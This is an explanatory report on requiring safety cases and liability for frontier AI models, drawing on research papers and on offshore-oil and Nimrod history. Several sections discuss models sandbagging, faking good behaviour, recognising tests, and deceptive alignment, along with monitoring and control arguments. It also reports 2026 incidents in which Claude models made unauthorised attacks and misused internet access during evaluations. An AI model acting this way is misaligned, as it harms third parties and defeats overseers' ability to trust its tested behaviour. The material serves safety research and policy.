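# Requiring safety cases before the release of advanced AI models, and the role of liability

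## What is a safety case, and what would it mean to require one before release?

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment, usually to persuade a regulator or a board of directors before a decision that would be hard to reverse. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, joined lately by some politicians and AI companies, have proposed that developers of frontier models should have to write one before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Release means making the model available outside the company, either as an online service or as downloadable weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The developer can't recall the weights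 once others have downloaded them.

Much of the same literature also covers liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. A law can require a company to produce safety evidence. A company might also produce it voluntarily, because it expects to pay if its model hurts someone and would rather discover the danger beforehand. How far liability can be relied on to have this effect is disputed.

### Claim, argument, evidence, conditions

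Many definitions of a safety case go back to a British military standard, Def Stan 00-56. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a short definition drawn from that standard, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Engineers at Adelard, a safety consultancy, use the plainer word "claims" for objectives.

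In a safety case for a passenger lift, the claim is that people can ride in it without serious risk of injury. The conditions, set out on a plate in the lift and in its maintenance contract, are that it carries only passengers, with a total weight of no more than 630 kg, and is inspected every six months. The evidence consists of a certificate for the steel ropes, the record of a test in which engineers overloaded the car and tripped its emergency brake, and the last inspector's notes.

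A safety case for a lift needs an argument as well as a folder of documents, and the argument runs roughly like this. The ropes can carry many times the full load, so they are very unlikely to break. If they do break, a brake grips the guide rails without using electricity, so a power cut can't disable it. A sensor holds the doors open when the car is too heavy, which keeps the load within the range the engineers tested. Once someone has written this argument down, a reader can challenge it, for instance by asking when anyone last checked the sensor. If the building's owner starts using the lift to move pianos, the safety case no longer applies, even though the lift itself hasn't changed.

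Buhl and colleagues sketch the same four parts for an AI model. The claim in their sketch is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The conditions include who can use the model (anyone with a free online account) and which protections are running (a second AI system that flags suspicious use to staff). They also allow for a year of better prompts and tools and a certain amount of further training. If the model improves beyond that margin, the developer must write a new case. The argument, called an inability argument, is that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The developer lists dangerous capabilities and uses evidence from test results, outside attackers' reports and expert opinion to show that the model has none of them.

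Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't vouch for its soundness. The difficulty is that no set of tests could directly measure a rate of one in ten million per year, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the reasoning that leads from the tests to that number.

### Documents that resemble a safety case

AI companies already publish a good deal about safety, some of which is easily mistaken for a safety case. A test report might show that a model answered 12% of a set of virology questions correctly, but readers have to work out for themselves whether 12% is low enough, and for what.

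A model card is a developer's short description of a model, its intended uses and its known limits. System cards are similar but newer, and usually longer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers adopt these cards unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a system. A card could contain all the facts a safety case needs and still not be one, if nobody has joined those facts into an argument with a conclusion that could turn out to be false.

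A published safety policy covers the company as a whole. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out the company's practices together with its older Preparedness Framework. Such policies typically name thresholds of dangerous capability and the protections the company will add when a model reaches them. A developer could write a safety case by showing that a particular model stays below the thresholds, but Buhl and colleagues point out that this would not be enough. The developer must also explain why staying below them keeps the risk acceptable, because a company can fully comply with a bad policy.

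Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power and petrochemicals, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a company to build or operate a site. An authority could also grant licences against a fixed checklist, without requiring anyone to make a safety argument.

### What changes when the safety case is compulsory

Some developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already write partial safety cases for specific risks, according to Ziosi and colleagues. But a company that writes a case for its own management can accept a weak one, or release the model anyway. A full requirement blocks release until a designated reviewer approves the case. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the reviewer withholds approval if the evidence is inconclusive.

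Lawmakers could adopt only some of these requirements. Buhl and colleagues describe a version in which developers must send safety cases to a regulator that cannot penalise them or stop a release. This would be a transparency rule, useful mainly for giving the regulator practice in reading safety cases. At the stricter end, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the US Senate to put the burden of proof on the developer and to let government or government-accredited auditors prohibit a release.

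Requiring safety cases also means deciding how much risk is acceptable. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators name categories of risk and set a ceiling for each. Their example for biological weapons made with AI is one in 100,000. They borrow the approach from fields such as nuclear power, where the designers of a US reactor must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They say explicitly that the AI figures are illustrative, and nobody has decades of operating records for AI like those that support the nuclear figure.

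### One inconclusive result under two rules

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps amateurs with a laboratory procedure that matters for biological weapons. It recruits 40 people, gives the model to 20 and lets the other 20 use only a search engine. Six people succeed with the model and three without it, a difference of 15 percentage points. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from about 10 points worse with the model to about 40 points better.

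If the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it, because zero lies well inside the interval and so nobody has shown that the model helps at all. If the developer must instead prove that the model adds no more than 5 points, it cannot release the model on the same data, because the interval reaches 40. The two rules agree when the evidence is clear in either direction, so the choice between them matters only in doubtful cases.

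Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) observe in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that didn't show the capability in the test may show it in a slightly different setting or after some further training. If that's right, a rule that blocks release only when danger is proven may let through many frontier models without anyone knowing whether they are safe.

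The rules also differ in who pays for the next experiment. When the regulator carries the burden of proof, a bigger trial could only hurt the developer's position, and the regulator may lack the access to the model needed to run one. When the developer carries the burden, it has to pay for the trial. In the example, it would need about 400 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 5 percentage points, assuming a result of 15% in both groups. The developer could also add protections, or narrow the conditions and offer the model only to laboratories it has vetted.

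One objection is that if tests can never rule out danger, no developer can prove a model safe, and the requirement amounts to a ban. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by asking developers to show that risk is within acceptable limits, not that there is none, which is easier when a model's capabilities are modest. The burden would therefore be light for weak models and grow with capability. For the strongest models, the requirement might still work as a ban until safety research catches up. Supporters would consider that the intended result, though a developer with a harmless but very capable model would disagree.

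A draft bill from October 2026 appears closer to the opposite approach, in which release is the default and the government must act to stop it. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the AI company Anthropic proposed to US lawmakers that the government could block the launch of a model found to pose a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026) writes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the block. Neely adds that the full text was unpublished and that much would depend on its clause about the burden of proof.

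### How the proposal entered AI policy

Bengio and 24 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kahneman, posted their paper in October 2023 and published it in *Science* in May 2024. They doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to judge frontier models unaided, and concluded that developers, who know their own systems best, should carry the burden of proof and meet it with safety cases. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts to check the cases, and "hold developers liable if their safety claims are later falsified", so a company could have to pay for a false safety claim. Bengio and colleagues wanted liability to cover harms that a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent, including those that foreseeably follow from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict.

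*Safety Cases* followed in March 2024 with a long account of how a developer might construct the argument. It also cites a bill then before the California legislature, under which developers would make a "positive safety determination" that a model had no hazardous capabilities. Wasil and colleagues published a paper in June, and Buhl and colleagues published another in October. The October paper is more a practical guide than a call for safety cases. It finds neither safety cases nor fixed rules better in the abstract, because safety cases cope better with fast-changing technology, while rules are easier for outsiders to check and for regulators to apply consistently. It also suggests that a regulator could later use the safety case to judge whether a developer had been negligent in deploying the model.

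In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In November, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in British AI safety arrangements, including missing safety evidence before release and inadequate liability.

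OpenAI's choice of training as the checkpoint highlights a weakness in requiring safety cases only "before release". The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that safety engineers have long treated them as documents that begin with the first design and last until the system is scrapped, and complain that AI researchers have reduced the idea to a check at the end. Engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step. Ziosi and colleagues also note that developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company first. A rule that applies only at release would not cover this internal deployment.

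### The vocabulary of liability

Tort law lets people who are harmed claim compensation from those responsible. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a sum meant to put the victim in the position they would have been in without the harm. An essay in Noema argues that this remedy fails for the worst AI disasters, which no insurer could cover.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The victim must show what a careful company would have done and that the defendant fell short of it. Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care was taken, and courts have traditionally reserved it for activities such as blasting with explosives. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier AI, partly because victims can't prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. Product liability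 holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product, such as a heater that catches fire in normal use.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can be made to hand over relevant documents. It can reveal some of what happens inside an AI lab, but only after someone has sued, and it covers only documents that exist.

The proposed link between liability and safety cases is that a developer who expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out about danger first. Put crudely, a test is worth buying when

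p × d × s × H > c

where p is the chance that the model has a harmful flaw, d the chance that the test catches it in time, s the share of the damage that the company expects to pay, H the damage and c the cost of the test and any repair. Suppose p is 2%, d is one half, H is $1 billion and c is $5 million. A company that expects to pay for everything saves $10 million on average and should run the test. If it expects to pay only 40%, perhaps because many victims will never prove their case, it saves $4 million and should not.

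The formula accounts only for the harm a test prevents, not for the record it leaves, which a court may see. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. A company lawyer might reply that a victim's lawyer will ask first for any report of a known danger.

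## How does a safety case argue that an AI model is safe, and how far can the argument be trusted?

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, divides the possible arguments from test results to a claim of safety into four categories. Much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on this scheme.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

An inability argument, the kind Buhl and colleagues sketch, is the claim that the model can't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every protection removed and plenty of computing power. It doesn't depend on the users, the company or the model behaving well. That makes it the natural argument for a model with downloadable weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the protections.

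In a safeguard argument, which Clymer and co-authors call a control argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing harm but argues that protective measures prevent it. A developer might screen requests with a second AI system, close suspicious accounts and vet customers. The evidence comes from a red team, whose job is to attack the system. The team lists the strategies a determined user could adopt and tries each one against the protections, assuming that some real users will find the best strategy. Developers can make the same kind of argument about a model that might itself try to do harm, by showing that monitoring and restrictions would stop it.

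A trustworthiness argument holds that a capable model is safe because it would not try to cause the harm. The developer tests the model's behaviour in many situations and then argues that it will behave the same way in use. This argument can fail if use differs from testing. Millions of users looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, will together put in more effort than any team of testers. A rare input that nobody tested might also trigger very bad behaviour. Worse, the model might fake good behaviour while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and co-authors thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental advances in research.

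Their last category, deference, relies on AI advisors' judgement that another system is safe. It first requires a trustworthiness argument for the advisors.

Clymer and co-authors expected developers to move through the categories in this order as models grew stronger. They also rated sixteen example arguments on practicality, the confidence each could give, and how well each would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three.

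### A cyber case, step by step

Inability arguments are the best understood, so they are a good way to show how a whole case fits together. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Several of them worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Their argument, without the notation, is roughly as follows.

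1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because it gives attackers no significant help with known kinds of attack and creates no dangerous new kinds.
2. For the known kinds, it is enough to examine the easiest harmful scenarios.
3. In one such scenario, the model helps a technical person with no security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity would.
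4. A model that made this possible would beat an apprentice's score on two sets of hacking puzzles, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them.
5. In testing, the model did not beat that score.
6. The testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to many of these steps, meaning reasons the evidence might not support the claim. Stating these openly makes the template more useful than a polished case would be.

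The first step does not put a number on "unacceptable", because nobody can yet connect puzzle scores to a yearly rate of disasters. It also claims that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, which no one can test for in advance. To support this claim, the template relies on company procedures under which staff will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when they find one, and take the model offline if necessary. But harm could occur before staff detect an attack, a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable product, and downloaded weights cannot be recalled. Feakins and colleagues add that the template attaches the documents about monitoring directly to the claim, with no argument in between. This omission matters because a quick response limits the damage from a new kind of attack but does not show that there won't be one.

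Steps 2 and 3 depend on a good list of scenarios. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer working alone may miss them. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities. Another assumption is that a model that fails at easy scenarios will also fail at hard ones. That is reasonable for human hackers, but AI models are often good at one task and poor at a seemingly easier one.

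The argument depends mostly on step 4. A computer can grade the puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, because the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. But it takes expert judgement or experiments to establish whether the puzzles resemble an attack on a power grid. Setting the threshold requires knowing how non-experts and apprentices score with only a search engine. Evaluators under commercial pressure could also choose puzzles that the model does badly on.

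Mistakes in running the tests could undermine step 5, so Goemans and colleagues want an independent reviewer to check the results. Testers also need to examine the model both in chat and as part of an agent, a program that lets the model act by itself with tools. A skilled attacker can build an agent and may do better with it than by chatting with the model.

By the second half of 2026, the inability argument no longer worked for the strongest models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models running without their cyber safeguards got into real computer systems during tests. A developer could hardly claim that such a model gives a non-expert no significant help. The developer would need a safeguard argument instead, though the inability argument might still work for weaker models or other kinds of harm.

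### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Every inability case has a step like step 4, because someone must show that a test score reflects what people could do with the model's help. For biology, the best public evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants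 the procedures, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

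This supports the fairly modest claim that the models of mid-2025 did not enable many novices to do this work, and probably did not multiply their success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. It also shows why high scores on biology questions are by themselves a poor guide to how much a model helps novices. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences for the cloning task, novices couldn't always tell that the sequences were wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

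The trial can't show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even this trial would not be enough for the developer in the earlier example, who must show that its model adds no more than 5 percentage points. By a standard calculation from the trial's figures, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with the models to about 7 points better.

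The trial's result also went out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still working in the laboratory. Developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared, six months after the last session, and several more generations have followed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people are getting better at using these tools. A developer could cite the trial in a safety case for a model no more capable than those of mid-2025. For a newer model, the developer would have to repeat the trial or explain why the model's extra ability makes no difference to laboratory work.

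### How doubts add up

Every step in such a case is uncertain, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify that uncertainty in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They examined one part of the cyber template, the developer's commitment to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three claims: the company detects the attack within one day, revises the safety case within five, and withdraws the model within one more. For illustration, they assume a reviewer is 60%, 90% and 80% confident in these claims. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43%. Barrett and colleagues' estimate fell to about 20% after they included the assumptions that connect the claims to one another and to the evidence.

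The fragment has seven parts, including those assumptions. The table gives the confidence that all seven hold, for several levels of confidence in each.

| Confidence in each part | Doubts independent | Doubts never coincide | Doubts always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% | 90% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |

The third column is 100% minus the sum of the doubts. This figure is exact only when no two doubts can be true at once, not when they are independent, as Barrett and colleagues state. Otherwise it is a lower limit, which is useful because it holds however the parts are connected. To be 95% confident in this small fragment, a reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that for a claim such as "executives will shut the model down within a day".

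The last column shows that dependence between steps can help. When all the steps are necessary, doubts with a common cause overlap, so they lower confidence in the argument less than separate doubts would. If a single understaffed team handles detection, revision and shutdown, all three may fail together, but the argument then has only one source of doubt.

The effect reverses when a developer offers several arguments, any one of which would be enough. Suppose an inability argument and a safeguard argument each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If both rely on the same testers, who have overlooked the same method of attack, the chance that both fail could be as high as 10%. A reviewer therefore has to check what the arguments have in common.

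Estimating the probabilities is the harder problem. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing some kind of expert, how likely various defeaters were to hold. The panel's estimates were 67% for developers having reasons not to shut a model down and 66% for evaluators under pressure biasing the choice of tasks. The answers varied little from run to run, which shows that the method is repeatable. But copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

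Every extra claim also lowers the total score, so a careful case that spells out its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them unstated. Barrett and colleagues used a method whose designers advise caution with absolute figures and recommend them mainly for less critical systems. The numbers are more useful for finding the weakest step in the argument, which the developer can then work on.

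### Getting a model to show what it can do

A low score may only mean that the testers did a poor job. They might have written clumsy prompts or left out tools that attackers would add. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells is an obvious thing to ask a model about.

Developers can respond by trying harder than most attackers would. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of better prompts, added tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) until the results stop improving. They also suggest setting the thresholds low, so that a moderate improvement after release doesn't make the model dangerous. This is a good answer when the attackers are amateurs. It is weaker against a state with a private collection of software flaws, because fine-tuning on those better examples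 could make the model more capable of attacks than it was in the developer's tests.

A model might also deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning also helps here. If training on human demonstrations fails to teach the model a task, Clymer and co-authors regard that as strong evidence that the model can't do the task by the demonstrated methods, though it might still know another way.

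### Models that recognise tests

A trustworthiness argument is harder to support. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes evaluations for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) as still at an early stage. It explains that they must establish whether a model will misbehave, whereas ordinary evaluations measure what it can do. Testers can push a model as hard as possible to measure its ability, but pushing it would not show how it behaves when left alone, so they must hope that the test resembles real life.

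Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models increasingly distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. A model's good behaviour in a test might therefore show only that it recognised the test.

An accident in 2026 gave a rare chance to check this. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July, during a routine test of hacking ability. The testers had given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports 19 unauthorised attacks on real people and organisations, 17 of them involving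 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, and noted that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The model misused access it already had, rather than breaking out of a closed test. A developer who makes a trustworthiness argument is claiming that its model won't misuse access in this way.

The incident is limited evidence because it came from a single evaluation, run without protections that customers' versions would have had. It weakens the argument that a model this capable would behave well without safeguards, but it does not affect arguments that rely on those safeguards.

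A model can also do harm when it mistakes a real environment for a test. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four other incidents found that the company's evaluation partner had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and continued. This is a concern for any safety case that argues a model behaves differently only when it thinks it is in a test, because the model can think so when its actions have real effects.

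One response is to gather evidence other than staged tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers experience with previous models and the monitoring of training. It also examines whether the model could keep a secret or reason without leaving a readable trace, abilities it would need for a serious deception. This uses an inability argument to support the trustworthiness argument, which is sensible as long as models lack those abilities.

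### Dangers nobody listed, and authors who want to pass

A safety case covers only the dangers its authors thought of. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse of general-purpose models as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the tools and software that others connect to it. The usual response is to monitor the model after release. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is circular. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't foresee the danger, but nobody can be sure of detecting something they can't describe, and the remaining risk is hard to estimate.

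Releasing a model in stages at least makes the surprises smaller. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour review before letting more of its own staff use it as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that review before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control, and it wants developers to seek new authorisation at each stage. If safety cases are required, this suggests approving a limited release first, then asking for a revised case that includes records from actual use before approving a wider release.

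Another objection is that the people who write the case work for a company that wants to release the model, and they set out to show that it is safe. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that agrees with what they already believe, could lead them to choose tests that are unlikely to reveal the dangerous ability. This is a familiar failing of safety cases. The standard example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge long-standing criticism that safety cases give false assurance. They also found little empirical evidence on whether the method works, although most practitioners believe that it does.

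Barrett and colleagues propose accepting that the people who write a safety case are partisan, and appointing opponents to challenge them, as in court. The team that wrote the case attacks it first, followed by colleagues who had no part in writing it, and then outsiders. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

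But opponents need something to examine. Vishwarupe and colleagues call it an "evidential inversion" that the safety claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. Important parts of the risk report for Mythos Preview remain redacted, and no outsider can rerun the central tests, even though outside bodies evaluated the model and Anthropic described it in a public technical report. For papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors show dangerous material to reviewers in confidence. If no outsider can check a claim even confidentially, authors could keep it in the paper as background but could not use it to justify a release. A regulator could adopt much the same rule.

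### The safety engineers' objection

Most of the objections so far come from people who work on AI, but Feakins and colleagues work in safety engineering and law at York. They doubt that what AI researchers produce should be called safety cases. They argue that researchers recommend safety cases because these have served other industries, but the recommendation only follows if AI researchers also adopt the methods that made safety cases effective there.

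Feakins and colleagues find several departures from those methods besides starting only when the model is finished. Clymer and co-authors suggest turning safety arguments into hard standards once they are well understood. Feakins and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of a safety case, which is to fit the particular system. Clymer and co-authors also propose that a reviewer read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, examined risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That is a fair point about history, but it doesn't show that adversarial review is a bad idea for AI. Other researchers write separate cases for phases such as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and so lose sight of how decisions in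 one phase cause trouble in another. None of the AI work that Feakins and colleagues list had been through formal peer review.

They warn of "paper safety", in which a document ratifies a decision someone has already made. They find the same worry in the work of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

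The proposed alternative starts with hazards, the possible sources of harm. The developer lists them in a log, removes those it can and makes the rest less likely or less severe. It then records the risk that remains and names someone responsible for accepting it. For information about biological weapons, the developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse, then deal with the requests that still get through.

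British practice is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this rule as a way to handle extreme risks, where even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to outweigh everything else. It isn't clear that the rule solves this problem, because if the possible loss has no limit, no precaution is ever grossly disproportionate, and somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

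Feakins and colleagues then rebuild a case around two hazards: dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear output, and deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues aims of its own while appearing to share its developer's. For each hazard, the developer must show sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In their diagram, the controls on dangerous output include filtered training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, identity checks and monitoring. The controls on deception include training the model so that its written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning more faithfully, checks of the model's internals for signs that it has detected an evaluation, and a second model that monitors the first.

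The structure improves on the cyber template. A reviewer can ask what the developer did at each stage, and a model that behaves well only in final testing would still have to get past the controls on training and use. But every result in the diagram is a placeholder such as "X%", and no threshold is given for "sufficiently controlled". Much of the evidence would again come from tests, including some that a deceptive model might recognise. Several placeholders also measure improvement rather than the remaining danger. A developer who reported that filtering had cut harmful outputs by 80% since its last model would still have to explain how much the other 20% could help a novice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks to study that kind of effect.

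## Did safety-case rules make other industries safer?

The argument for borrowing safety cases from older industries depends on whether they worked there. Britain's offshore oil industry is a good place to check, because it switched to safety cases at a known date, after a disaster that a public inquiry examined in detail.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On 6 July 1988, explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform off the coast of Scotland, and 167 people died. Government inspectors had visited weeks before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" (Steinzor, 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*). The inspectors' department was also responsible for promoting oil production.

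Britain already had detailed offshore safety rules, which it had introduced slowly. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, traces them back to the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem in 1965, which killed 13 people. Operators then followed an industry code with no legal force. Parliament passed an act in 1971 that allowed binding regulations, but officials did not finish them until 1980. The last regulations, on keeping wells under control, came when several of the largest North Sea fields were already producing.

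In response to Cullen's report, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, and from 1992 required the operator of each installation to submit a safety case to HSE for acceptance.

Company staff or hired consultants write the safety case. One consultant estimated that it runs to 390 to 610 pages for a medium-sized production platform. It covers matters such as staff training, emergency shut-off equipment, control of subcontractors and what the crew should do in an emergency. Its readers are the consultants, senior managers, the HSE official assigned to it and, in limited circumstances, a workers' representative. An operator can't run an installation without a safety case that HSE has accepted, so it has to improve a rejected one or leave the installation idle. After acceptance, the operator must keep the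 safety case up to date and review it every five years. Until HSE relaxed the rules in 2005, the review was due every three years.

### Disasters, leaks and injuries

Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, looked for proof that the new system had worked. He is a sociologist who supports safety cases, and he was writing for a US government agency that was considering them. In 1980 a drilling rig capsized in Norwegian waters and killed 123 people, and the Piper Alpha disaster followed eight years later. At that rate one might expect about six more disasters in the next 25 years, but there were none in Britain or in Norway, which adopted a similar system at about the same time.

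Hopkins warns that these numbers are too small to rely on. The earlier rate is also inflated, because the eight years begin and end with a disaster. If we spread the same two disasters over the 25 years from the mid-1960s, when drilling was getting under way, we would expect two in the next 25 years. Even if the risk had not changed, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

Leaks of oil and gas are more informative because they are far more common than disasters and can lead to them. Significant and major leaks in British waters fell by at least half after 1992, which is probably the best figure in favour of safety cases. But minor leaks showed no consistent trend, and the fall in larger ones had stopped by about 2006. Hopkins gives no comparable series for the years before 1992, so the fall can't be compared with the trend under the old system.

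Nobody seems to have separated the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The new regulator had no duty to promote oil production, and the government followed Cullen's recommendation to keep some detailed rules alongside the safety cases. Companies might also have improved their practices anyway.

The European Commission claimed that safety cases had halved the risk of a major accident in Britain, citing a 50% fall in the rate of injuries and deaths. Hopkins rejects this inference because injury rates mostly reflect everyday hazards such as falls, and companies have often had very low injury rates shortly before a major accident. He gives more weight to a comparison of Norway and the United States from 2007 to 2009, when Norway had fewer fires, collisions and losses of well control, and a lower death rate. But the two countries differ in many ways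 besides their use of safety cases.

The most damaging evidence came from HSE's own inspectors, who examined 100 offshore installations and reported in 2007 that the physical plant was in poor condition at more than half of them, according to Steinzor. The ventilation systems that should seal the crew's refuge against smoke and gas failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Managers were relying on theoretical risk assessments to make up for worn-out equipment. Installations evidently operated for years with accepted safety cases and failing safety equipment. Paterson considers the approach basically sound but in need of improvement. That seems fair, since the regulator did eventually inspect the installations, but someone who read only the safety cases would have had little reason to worry.

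Reviews of safety cases as a method offer little more certainty. Vectra, a consultancy, reviewed the literature for HSE in 2003 and found good support for the claim that writing a safety case helps companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. The effect on safety culture was less clear. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", although all three work in the field. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They add that other safety methods are just as hard to evaluate. They think the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives for the same money, but no study has answered it.

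### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a military reconnaissance aircraft that Britain's air force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received a fire warning. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the warning the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

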